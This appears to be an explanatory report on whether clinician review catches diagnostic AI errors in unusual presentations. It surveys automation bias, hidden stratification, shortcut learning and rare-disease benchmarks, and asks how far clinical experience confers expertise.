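# Clinician experience as a safeguard against AI diagnostic error in unusual cases

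## What does it mean to rely on the clinician to catch an AI's diagnostic errors?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, predict which patients are likely to get worse soon, and suggest possible diagnoses. The usual safeguard against its mistakes is a doctor or nurse who sees the AI's output and then makes or confirms the decision, a workflow known as human in the loop. Toro-Tobon (2026) reports in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend some version of it.

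Relying on the clinician is especially appealing when an illness is rare or looks unlike the textbook. The reasoning is that AI systems learn from past cases, and an experienced clinician can deal with a patient whom those cases did not cover. *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management*, a review of software that outlines the body's main artery on scans, lists reliability in rare cases among the needs that a physician's check meets.

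In an invented case, a 79-year-old woman with diabetes comes to an emergency department at night. She has felt sick since the previous morning and is too tired to climb stairs, but she has no chest pain. She is having a heart attack. The physician types her history into an AI system, which lists gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, as the first possible diagnosis and heart attack as the fifth. Her electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, looks normal. The physician can send her home with a drug that reduces stomach acid, or keep her and measure troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood.

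The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* by Mills, Newby and colleagues, the international consensus on what counts as a heart attack, reports that many patients lack the classical symptoms and that the ECG is often normal or inconclusive. Heart attacks without chest pain are more common in older people and in people with diabetes. These patients are also more likely to be diagnosed late and to die in hospital.

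### What the clinician sees

The AI in this case is a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. It takes a patient's history in ordinary words and returns a ranked list of diagnoses, often with a paragraph of reasons for each. Two other kinds of tool, which look quite different on the screen, could also have been used in the woman's care.

An image detector searches a scan or live video for particular findings and marks them with a box or a coloured overlay. If the physician had ordered a chest X-ray, a detector would have looked for what its developers had trained it to find, such as pneumonia, and left the image unmarked. The unmarked image would have given the physician no information about the arteries of the patient's heart.

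A classifier assigns a category, such as benign or malignant for a skin lesion. A risk score combines age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results into a number, such as the probability that the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Often the clinician sees only an alert when that number crosses a threshold. With an ordinary pulse and blood pressure, the woman might not trigger one.

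Unlike older instruments, all of these systems give the physician an interpretation. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that this interpretation enters the physician's reasoning directly, whereas a troponin test gives a measurement that the physician still has to interpret.

When the output arrives also varies. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 140 studies for *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, distinguish AI that assists or acts as a second reader, AI that sorts the queue or allocates cases, and AI that drafts an answer for a clinician to verify. A clinician who verifies a drafted answer at least sees the case, but a sorting error can push the patient down the queue before any clinician has looked at her.

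*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes the human-in-the-loop workflow from two other kinds of deployment. In silent deployment, the hospital logs the AI's outputs but doesn't show them to anyone who makes decisions. In human-on-the-loop deployment, the AI starts an action and staff review it afterwards.

### Unusual presentations, and who is equipped for them

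An unusual presentation is a case that departs from the typical picture in one of three ways. A common disease can cause atypical signs, as in the woman's heart attack. The disease itself can be rare. Or the patient or image can differ from the AI's training data, even if a clinician would find nothing odd about it. For example, a child's X-ray is routine for a children's radiologist but unlike anything in the training data of a detector trained only on adults. So a case can be unusual for the clinician, the AI or both, and the safeguard should work best when the case is unusual only for the AI.

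How unusual the woman's heart attack is depends on how one defines a typical case. In *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, which drew on a registry of 3,501 heart attacks, almost 40% of patients lacked typical chest pain, but only 4.8% had no pain in either the chest or the upper abdomen. The figure also varies with age and sex. Among older patients with a form of heart attack that does show on the ECG, *Gender Differences among Elderly Patients with Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* reports no chest pain in 22.2% of women and 12.3% of men. Mills and colleagues discourage calling heart attack symptoms "typical" or "atypical", because clinicians apply "atypical" more often to women and the label may itself contribute to late diagnosis. Their warning is fair, because "unusual" describes how a case compares with what clinicians and AI systems have learned to expect, and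 those expectations can be wrong about whole groups of people.

The safeguard also depends on which clinician checks the AI's diagnosis. Experience means years in practice or the number of cases a clinician has seen, while expertise means measured diagnostic accuracy. Hospitals tend to use experience as a stand-in for expertise because it is recorded in personnel files, whereas measuring expertise requires someone to score diagnoses against confirmed answers. But an experienced clinician can lack expertise in a rare disease. A physician may practise for thirty years and see the disease once or never, or see it and send the patient home without learning what happened next.

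### The four outcomes of checking an AI

An AI's answer can be right or wrong, and the clinician reviewing it can accept or overrule it. The table applies this to an AI that ranks gastritis first among the possible diagnoses.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Right answer accepted: another patient does have gastritis, and the physician treats it. | Right answer overruled: the physician diagnoses that patient with a heart attack. |
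| **AI is wrong** | Wrong answer accepted: the woman goes home with an acid reducer. | Wrong answer caught: the physician measures troponin and finds the heart attack. |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the clinician turns into a correct diagnosis. If the AI wrongly diagnoses gastritis and the physician changes the diagnosis to gallstones, which is also wrong, the physician has overruled the AI without catching the error. A wrongful override occurs when the clinician replaces a correct AI diagnosis with a wrong one.

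Both quantities decide whether checking helps. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the catch rate, and *w* the share of the AI's right answers that the clinician wrongly overrides. The share of patients who end up with the right diagnosis is then

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose the clinician catches half of the AI's errors but changes one in twenty of its correct answers to a wrong one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, checking raises accuracy from 90% to 90.5%, which hardly justifies the time it takes. If the AI is right only half the time, as it might be on a batch of unusual cases, the same clinician raises accuracy from 50% to 72.5%. The argument for the safeguard therefore depends heavily on unusual cases, and on the clinician still catching half the errors in them, a rate that can't be calculated from the formula.

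*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore or reject AI recommendations even when they are correct. Sometimes this distrust is reasonable because the tool has often been wrong. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing judgement, gives the hypothetical example of a ward nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. She will usually be right, but the same habit will lead her to dismiss a true alert.

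### Automation bias

The opposite tendency, automation bias, has a longer research history, much of it in aviation. It means following an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues defined it more broadly, as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring). By that definition, the bias begins when a person stops looking for information, before they encounter any conflicting evidence.

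It leads to two kinds of mistake:

- A commission error is a mistake that a clinician makes by following a wrong AI suggestion. The physician reads "gastritis", passes over the woman's age and diabetes, and discharges her.
- An omission error is a miss that occurs because the AI raised no alert. The risk score stays below its threshold, so the physician never thinks of measuring troponin.

A wrong diagnosis that matches the AI's does not prove automation bias, because the physician might have diagnosed gastritis anyway. To tell whether the AI led to the error, one needs to know the clinician's unaided performance, meaning how well he or she diagnoses without AI.

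Omission errors are the easier kind to overlook because there is no output on the screen to disagree with. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, argues that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as active reassurance, and that this becomes more dangerous as they trust the system more. Some of that reassurance is rational, but it can mislead in unusual cases. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of a group of patients have a disease, and that an alert fires for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. A patient without an alert then has about a 1% chance of having the disease, so the clinician has good reason to relax. If the patients have an unusual presentation, and the alert fires for only 40% of those with the disease, that chance rises to about 7% with everything else unchanged, yet the clinician sees the same screen.

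### How often diagnosis goes wrong without AI

Having clinicians check an AI's diagnoses is not a simple remedy, because clinicians make many diagnostic errors themselves. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* that about 795,000 Americans a year die (371,000) or suffer permanent disability (424,000) because someone missed or delayed the diagnosis of a dangerous disease.

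The team estimated the number of people harmed by multiplying the yearly cases of each major disease by rates of error and harm from earlier research. For stroke, 952,000 cases and a 17.5% error rate give about 166,000 missed or late diagnoses, and a 9.8% serious-harm rate gives about 94,000 deaths and disabilities. The same method gave a total of 603,000 serious harms across vascular disease, infection and cancer. In clinical studies, those categories account for 75.8% of serious diagnostic harm, so the team divided by 0.758 to estimate the total for all diseases.

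Any weaknesses in the inputs carry over to an estimate built this way. The researchers give a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a more cautious count of cases lowers the total to 549,000, which is still very large. Several of the error rates, including those for stroke and heart attack, come from the team's own earlier review of emergency care. Ten emergency-medicine organisations objected to that review's sources, interpretation of the data and accuracy, according to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*. The researchers also concede that nobody knows how many of these harms better diagnosis would have prevented. However, the total would be higher if it included harm from diagnosing diseases that patients do not have.

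The differences between diseases are more relevant to this safeguard. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that clinicians miss or diagnose late 1.5% of heart attacks and 62.1% of spinal abscesses, which are pockets of infection near the spinal cord that affect about 14,000 Americans a year. Clinicians look for heart attacks constantly and have a good blood test for them. The 1.5% is also an average across all heart attack patients, including those with obvious chest pain, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians miss a heart attack in someone with a less typical presentation, such as a woman with nausea.

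### What the safeguard assumes

AHRQ, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians who work with AI as moving from decision-maker to reviewer and becoming the "final filter". It adds that this depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had already raised the same doubt in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, and Toro-Tobon calls the assumption that clinicians will catch AI errors "fragile". That assumption requires the clinician both to see the error and to act on it.

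The error is hard to see because the AI's list would look the same if its top diagnosis, gastritis, were correct. To catch it, the physician has to know that heart attacks in older diabetic patients can present as nausea, or sense that this woman is sicker than her numbers indicate. Routine use of AI may weaken that skill. A plausible suggestion also makes less common alternatives harder to think of, which AHRQ lists as functional fixedness. An emergency physician at night may also know very little about the patient, having met her ten minutes earlier. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, instead describes a human in the loop who "presumably knows the patient".

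Clinicians who suspect an AI error may still hesitate to act on it. Toro-Tobon gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a lump in the thyroid to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the flag may mean an unnecessary biopsy. Overruling it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and being liable if the tool turns out to be right. Clinicians may also hesitate when a tool has flagged nothing. In *Deciding with the machine*, a novice notices a patient's subtle decline but lacks the confidence to contradict the system, and puts off reporting the decline because "the system did not flag anything".

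Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for a real check. Knowledge of the system and time to assess its output help a clinician notice an error, while authority to challenge the recommendation and a practical ability to intervene help the clinician act on it. *Beyond Automation* notes that European law already requires that people be able to override high-risk AI, but that power is of little use to a physician who hasn't noticed the error.

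The success rates of the steps also multiply. If physicians notice 60% of an AI's errors, act on 80% of those they notice, and reach the right diagnosis in 90% of the cases where they act, they catch about 43% of the errors (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9), and more than half still reach the patient.

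## Why do diagnostic AI systems fail on unusual cases, and how often?

Diagnostic AI tends to be wrong more often on unusual cases, partly because of its training data and partly because of how people test it and what they ask it.

### Too few examples

Developers train an image model by running it on thousands of labelled scans and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its total error. Common conditions make up most of that total, so they shape the model far more than rare ones. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused at their lower ends. It affects about 1 in 500 people, so a random set of 10,000 abdominal scans would include about 20 cases. A model that always answered "two separate kidneys" would be right on 99.8% of the scans, so training would have very little error to correct.

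Researchers tested 25 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand has. The models' average accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on unusual anatomy. Three medical students who answered the same questions did far better.

| | Correct on typical anatomy | Correct on unusual anatomy | Gave the "typical" answer on unusual anatomy |
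|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.1% | 26.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the models tested on typical anatomy but had one of the lower scores on unusual anatomy, so a good result on ordinary images did not predict a good result on unusual ones. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models gave the number of kidneys as two 96% of the time.

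The obvious remedies didn't help much. Within one family of models, increasing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from 2 billion to 235 billion raised accuracy on unusual anatomy from 25.0% to 25.9%. Warning the models that a rare variant might be present raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for most of them, and giving them more time to reason made little difference.

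The 28% figure does not predict the error rate in a clinic, because Mayer and colleagues chose images for which a model's default answer would be wrong, and they asked about anatomy rather than disease. The leading models in the test date from 2025, and the result may not apply to detectors trained for a single task. But the students' scores show that the images were not especially hard to read.

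### Good averages that hide a bad subgroup

A developer who tests a model on a large set of cases may never notice this kind of failure. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named it "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when one label, such as "hip fracture", covers several groups of cases that look different, and the model does badly on a group nobody has labelled separately.

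One model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures on X-rays, but when a radiologist sorted the fractures by type, it had detected only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures were such a small share of the total that the model would still have detected about 93% of all the fractures if it had missed every subtle one.

The cases a diagnostic model handles badly can be the ones that matter most. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that counts plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Such a model might recognise ordinary plasma cells well but fail on an abnormal variant that occurs mostly in aggressive disease.

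### Shortcuts

Sometimes a model gets the right answers from the wrong part of the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an example in a model for detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. Doctors usually treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In the test images, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain, because the hospital had taken the X-ray after treatment started. A drain is easier to see than the edge of a collapsed lung, which can be faint, so a model that learns to detect drains will get most of these cases right.

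A radiologist who reviewed the model's misses noticed that many of the patients had no drain. The researchers then measured the model's AUC separately for patients with and without one. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with a pneumothorax a higher score than a random X-ray without one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. The model did worst where a diagnosis would have been most useful, because a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain may still be untreated and can kill the patient.

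That model is old, but researchers still report the problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) attributes failures in medical imaging to similar cues, including marks particular to one hospital's images. It adds that the groups a model fails on often don't match the patient details developers have on record, such as age or sex. A hospital can therefore miss such a group even if it checks those details.

### Familiar patterns and irrelevant order

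Language models can also default to a familiar diagnosis. Nausea with a normal ECG usually has a harmless cause, and a model that gives too much weight to that pattern will rank gastritis first even when the patient is 79 and has diabetes.

*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) compared four models on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The models did worse and were less consistent on the rare disease. Judging from the errors, the researchers think the models had trouble using findings that should have ruled out a diagnosis.

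Changing the order of the answer options can also change a model's diagnosis. *CaseScope* (2026), a test of pathology diagnosis, gave models ten possible diagnoses for each case and repeated the question with the options in different orders. Commercial models picked the right diagnosis in 57.3% to 78.3% of cases when tested with one order, but picked it in all ten orders in only 31.9% to 61.7% of cases. Clinicians rarely give an AI ten options to choose from, so this exact problem may not arise on a ward, but the result is still a reason not to put much trust in a single answer.

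### Answering only the question asked

A language model can also fail to mention a danger that is described in its input. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each containing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air presses on the heart and lungs. When asked for all significant findings, the models almost always mentioned the life-threatening one. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%.

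Shin named this the inattentional gap, after the human tendency to overlook something unexpected while concentrating on a task. The gap varied widely between models. Under narrow instructions, GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding, although only nine pairs of its answers were usable for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83% to 96%. So the omission is common but avoidable. In a smaller test, a second model checked for anything the first had left out. It recovered every missing finding, but also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases with no dangerous finding.

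This is a single-author study with invented cases, and language models graded most of the answers. The case descriptions stated the dangerous finding in words, so the main experiment tests whether a model will mention a finding and gives little evidence of whether it could see one on a scan. The models were following Shin's narrow instructions, but clinicians ask narrow questions all the time. If a physician asks which acid reducer suits a 79-year-old with gastritis, the model may recommend one without mentioning her heart.

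### Why a wrong answer can look confident

AI systems often don't show lower confidence on unusual cases, though it would help if they did. For classifiers, this is partly because a typical classifier gives each category a percentage, and the percentages must add up to 100. If the only categories are "benign" and "malignant", a classifier shown a rare skin infection can't answer "neither". It has to divide 100% between the two, and it can give almost all of it to one.

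The software may then hide the model's uncertainty. Gitau describes a borderline bone marrow cell that a model scores as 52% likely to be a plasma cell and 48% likely to be another type. If the screen shows only the top category, the pathologist reads "plasma cell" and can't tell that the two scores were close.

Developers can check whether a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. But this check also averages over all cases. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on 1,000 cases, of which 900 are typical and 100 are unusual. If it is right on 95% of the typical cases and 45% of the unusual ones, it is right on 900 of the 1,000. It passes the check, even though its confidence on the unusual cases is twice what it should be.

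Mayer and colleagues gave models the option to answer "Unsure". Leading models chose it for 3.1% of the typical images and 2.5% of the unusual ones, even though they got the unusual ones wrong far more often.

Some developers add separate software that measures how much a new image differs from the training images. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), this works for images that are obviously different. It is less reliable for subtle differences in how a hospital took the image, which can lower a model's accuracy without triggering a warning.

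### Tests on atypical presentations and rare diseases

Older tests on written cases found a large drop in accuracy on unusual cases. *Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* reports that one AI symptom checker's accuracy was about 40% lower on atypical presentations than on typical ones, and about 30% lower on uncommon diseases than on common ones.

In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (2024), Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, on 25 descriptions of real patients who had common diseases with atypical signs. Two physicians had sorted the cases into four levels of atypicality. ChatGPT included the correct diagnosis in its first five suggestions for 67% of the least atypical cases, falling to 44%, 25% and 17% as the cases became more atypical. It ranked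 the correct diagnosis of heart attack second for a 55-year-old woman, but left a 60-year-old man's aortic tear off its list.

The trend is plausible, but the first and last groups had only six patients each. The paper's list of cases also shows five correct answers in the first group, while its summary gives four. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

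For rare diseases there are newer tests, and their results differ widely:

- *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested five freely available models on 145 hospital patients with confirmed rare diseases, and they did poorly. In most of the failures the relevant signs were in the material. The models just didn't rank the right disease among their first ten suggestions.
- Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis*, took 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* Four models got between 16% and 39% right, and the newer ones did better. Television plots are a weak stand-in for patients, however.
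- *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) tested a system called CaBot on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose illness earlier doctors could not explain. The network had reached a diagnosis for 26 of them, and CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13.

Other doctors had already failed to diagnose those 26 patients, so the score of one half can't be compared directly with a score on hospital patients whose rare disease was already in their notes. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes the early results on rare disease as mixed and often contradictory, and differences in case difficulty probably explain some of that.

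### Where AI matches or beats physicians

There is also strong evidence that language models can handle hard cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lung who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. An AI model that read the records pointed instead, correctly, to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

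The case comes from *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers released a first version in December 2024, and *Science* published the final version in April 2026. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and its successor, o1.

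One experiment tested o1-preview on 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes diagnostic puzzles that are hard even for specialists. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. On the 70 cases that an earlier study had given to GPT-4, o1-preview found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4. The journal's cases are on the internet, so the model might have seen the answers during training. To check this, the researchers compared cases from before and after its training data ended. Its list included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

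The other experiment used real, randomly selected emergency patients. At three points from arrival to admission, o1 and two experienced physicians each suggested diagnoses from the records available at the time. Two other physicians scored the suggestions without knowing who had written them, and for more than four in five they said they couldn't tell. In the published version, which covers 76 patients, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis for 67% on arrival, compared with 55% and 50% for the physicians. The gap was smaller by admission. In the first version, which covers 79 patients, o1 reached 79.7% at admission, and the physicians 75.9% and 68.4%.

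These results are impressive, and o1 is no longer a new model. They show that AI can manage more than textbook cases. But two physicians at one hospital are a small comparison group, and the average for randomly chosen patients doesn't show how the model does on the unusual ones. This second limitation raises the same worry as hidden stratification. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield makes the point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, noting that the study doesn't analyse whether the model's errors were concentrated among older people, people who don't speak English, or patients with atypical presentations.

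The researchers also checked whether the model listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, using only what was known when the patient arrived. In the median case it listed 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the physicians.

Language models do well on the journal's puzzles, while vision-language models miscount kidneys. One likely reason is the difference in their training data. Hospitals' image archives mostly contain common findings, but medical journals are full of rare diseases because doctors write up the cases that surprised them. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 may have hundreds of published descriptions for a language model to learn from. If this is right, language models should do best on rare diseases that doctors have described often and in detail, and worse on patients who don't match the descriptions.

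### What a written case leaves out

In all these written tests, someone had already seen the patient, decided what to ask and chosen what to write down. Adam Rodman, a senior researcher on the o1-preview study, told Narang (2026, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*) that language models are very good at using information a physician has gathered. They are not good at the rest of the process, such as examining a patient, hearing hesitation in a voice or phoning someone who knows more. Rodman also told Michigan Public that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

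AI systems did much worse in one study of patients in an ordinary clinic. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* gave three AI systems structured notes and chest X-rays from 120 patients with lung complaints. ChatGPT-5.2 agreed with the reference diagnosis in 65.0% of cases, Microsoft Copilot in 63.3% and Gemini 3 Flash in 48.3%. The physicians' primary diagnosis agreed with the reference in 90.8%. Physicians also made the reference diagnosis, which may have raised that figure, but the gap between them and the AI systems is wide.

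AI models also do worse when information about a case is missing. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases. They revealed each case in stages and had medical students score the answers against a medical manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models did well once they had all the information but were poor at listing the possible diagnoses before then.

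This seems to conflict with the emergency-room experiment, where o1's lead over physicians was largest on arrival, when the records contained the least information. Both results can be true because one study compared the models with a manual and the other compared a model with physicians. Early in a case, a model's list of possible diagnoses can be poor and still be better than the physician's.

Neither study shows what happens when the AI receives slanted information. In the example of the 79-year-old woman, the model can use her trouble with the stairs only if the physician asked about it and typed it in. A physician who already suspects gastritis may ask about meals and antacids instead, and give the model a history that makes gastritis the most likely diagnosis.

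## What does experience add when a patient does not fit the usual picture?

An experienced physician may hear that a 79-year-old woman with diabetes feels sick and can't climb the stairs, and think of her heart before she has finished talking. Psychologists explain that speed with illness scripts, a concept that Feltovich and Barrows introduced in the 1980s, according to *Clinical reasoning in pharmacy*. An illness script is a pattern in a clinician's memory of how a disease comes about and what it looks like. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* gives it three parts:

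- **Enabling conditions** make the disease more likely. For a heart attack they include old age and diabetes.
- **The fault** is what has gone wrong in the body, such as a blocked artery that starves part of the heart muscle of blood.
- **The consequences** are the symptoms and signs, such as chest pain or, in some patients, nausea and exhaustion.

Clinicians build scripts largely from the patients they have seen, so their scripts depend partly on where they trained and which diseases are common there. A physician who has only seen heart attacks with chest pain will have a script in which chest pain is nearly essential. One who has also treated older diabetic patients whose heart attacks caused nausea has a second version of that script.

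### From recognition to checking

Sánchez describes diagnosis as a mix of fast pattern recognition and slow, deliberate comparison of explanations. Experts move between the two. Working memory limits the slow mode. It holds only about four chunks of information, so a busy physician can't weigh ten diagnoses at once.

In the woman's case, nausea brings gastritis to mind almost immediately, and more easily still if an AI has listed it first. The physician then checks whether gastritis explains everything and finds that it explains the nausea but not why she is too tired to climb stairs. So the physician looks for a script that covers both symptoms, and a heart attack in an older person with diabetes fits. The normal ECG is only weak evidence against a heart attack, so the physician measures troponin.

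Firefighters work in a similar way. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe fire commanders who usually came up with a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition and Klein studying its successes, and they were surprised by how much they agreed. Both regard the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a mark of real expertise.

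Some physicians are better at this than others with similar experience. *Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians* compared physicians whose peers regarded them as expert diagnosticians with other physicians. The experts had practised for an average of 25.4 years and the others for 21.3. The experts were better at searching for and selecting illness scripts, but not significantly better at the other elements of diagnostic reasoning.

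Clinicians also diagnosed simulated cases with vague symptoms fairly accurately in a study by Hertwig, Meier and Nickel (2013), *Correlates of diagnostic accuracy in patients with nonspecific complaints*. Their diagnoses were especially accurate when the history contained details that suited their rules of thumb.

### What the clinician may know and the AI may not

The woman's physician can feel that her skin is cold and damp, notice that she plays down her symptoms while her daughter looks frightened, and ask whether her brothers had heart trouble. The AI has this information only if someone types it in.

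This advantage is plausible, but Sánchez, who makes a similar comparison between clinicians and algorithms, calls the clinician's better grasp of context a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. Extra information can also mislead. Knowing that a stomach virus is going round the woman's care home makes a stomach illness a better guess for most residents, but it also makes her heart attack easier for the physician to miss.

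The best example of knowledge that an AI would lack comes from neonatal intensive care. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests turned positive, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers took them through specific incidents and identified the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and built a training programme around the cues.

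A language model can't learn a cue from text if nobody has written it down, and a risk score built on adult patients could get some of these cues backwards. But interviews about particular incidents don't show how often the nurses raised false alarms.

### When intuition is reliable

Kahneman and Klein argue that people develop skilled intuition only when their environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and they have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. The neonatal nurses met both conditions. Sick infants do show early signs, the nurses saw many such infants, and the blood tests later showed them whether they had been right. Long-range political forecasting lacks that regularity, and experienced experts did no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers.

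A rare disease may well meet the first condition, because its signs can be quite regular, but doctors get little practice at recognizing it. If one person in 100,000 develops a disease each year, a family doctor with 2,000 patients can expect one case every fifty years.

Even with common diseases, physicians may not find out whether they were right. A physician who sends the woman home with an acid reducer may hear nothing more because she goes to another hospital or dies at home, and to the physician this looks the same as a recovery. Kahneman and Klein call environments "wicked" when people learn the wrong lessons from them. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he was predicting.

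The two conditions are therefore met more fully for some unusual presentations than for others. Emergency physicians see many heart attacks without chest pain, but they don't always learn which ones they missed. With rare diseases, they also see too few cases. A children's radiologist can have both practice and feedback in reading children's X-rays, even when the images are unusual for the AI.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review that sorted professions by whether experience had produced expertise. Livestock judges and chess masters had expertise, stockbrokers did not, and physicians appeared in both groups because they had it for only some of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise". A senior physician's job title doesn't show which tasks they are expert in.

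### Do doctors get better with years in practice?

Studies of doctors' careers mostly do not show that care improves with experience. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected 62 evaluations that related years in practice, or age, to medical knowledge or quality of care. Performance fell with experience on every outcome in 32 of them and on some outcomes in another 13. Thirteen found no association, two found that performance rose and then fell, and only two found any improvement without a decline.

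The decline was clearest for knowledge, where all 12 studies found it. Of the 24 studies on diagnosis, screening and prevention, 15 found that doctors with longer careers followed recommended practice less closely. In one study in the review, which covered 278 psychiatrists, the odds of correctly diagnosing depression were about 41% lower for every ten extra years of age or practice.

This evidence has limited relevance to unusual cases. Much of it measures whether doctors know and follow current recommendations, and Choudhry and colleagues note that this knowledge easily goes out of date. A doctor can be behind on screening guidelines and still be good at recognising that a patient is seriously ill.

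Later research is more mixed:

- *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, a follow-up review, found no clear link between experience and overall quality. It did find safer care from more experienced doctors, particularly in surgery.
- Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026), in *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 17 studies covering 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons generally had lower patient mortality, whereas in the few studies of non-surgical care the younger physicians did.
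- *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Physicians in General Medical Knowledge* found that physicians' general knowledge still declined with years since graduation, by between 4% in Spain and 10% in Portugal.

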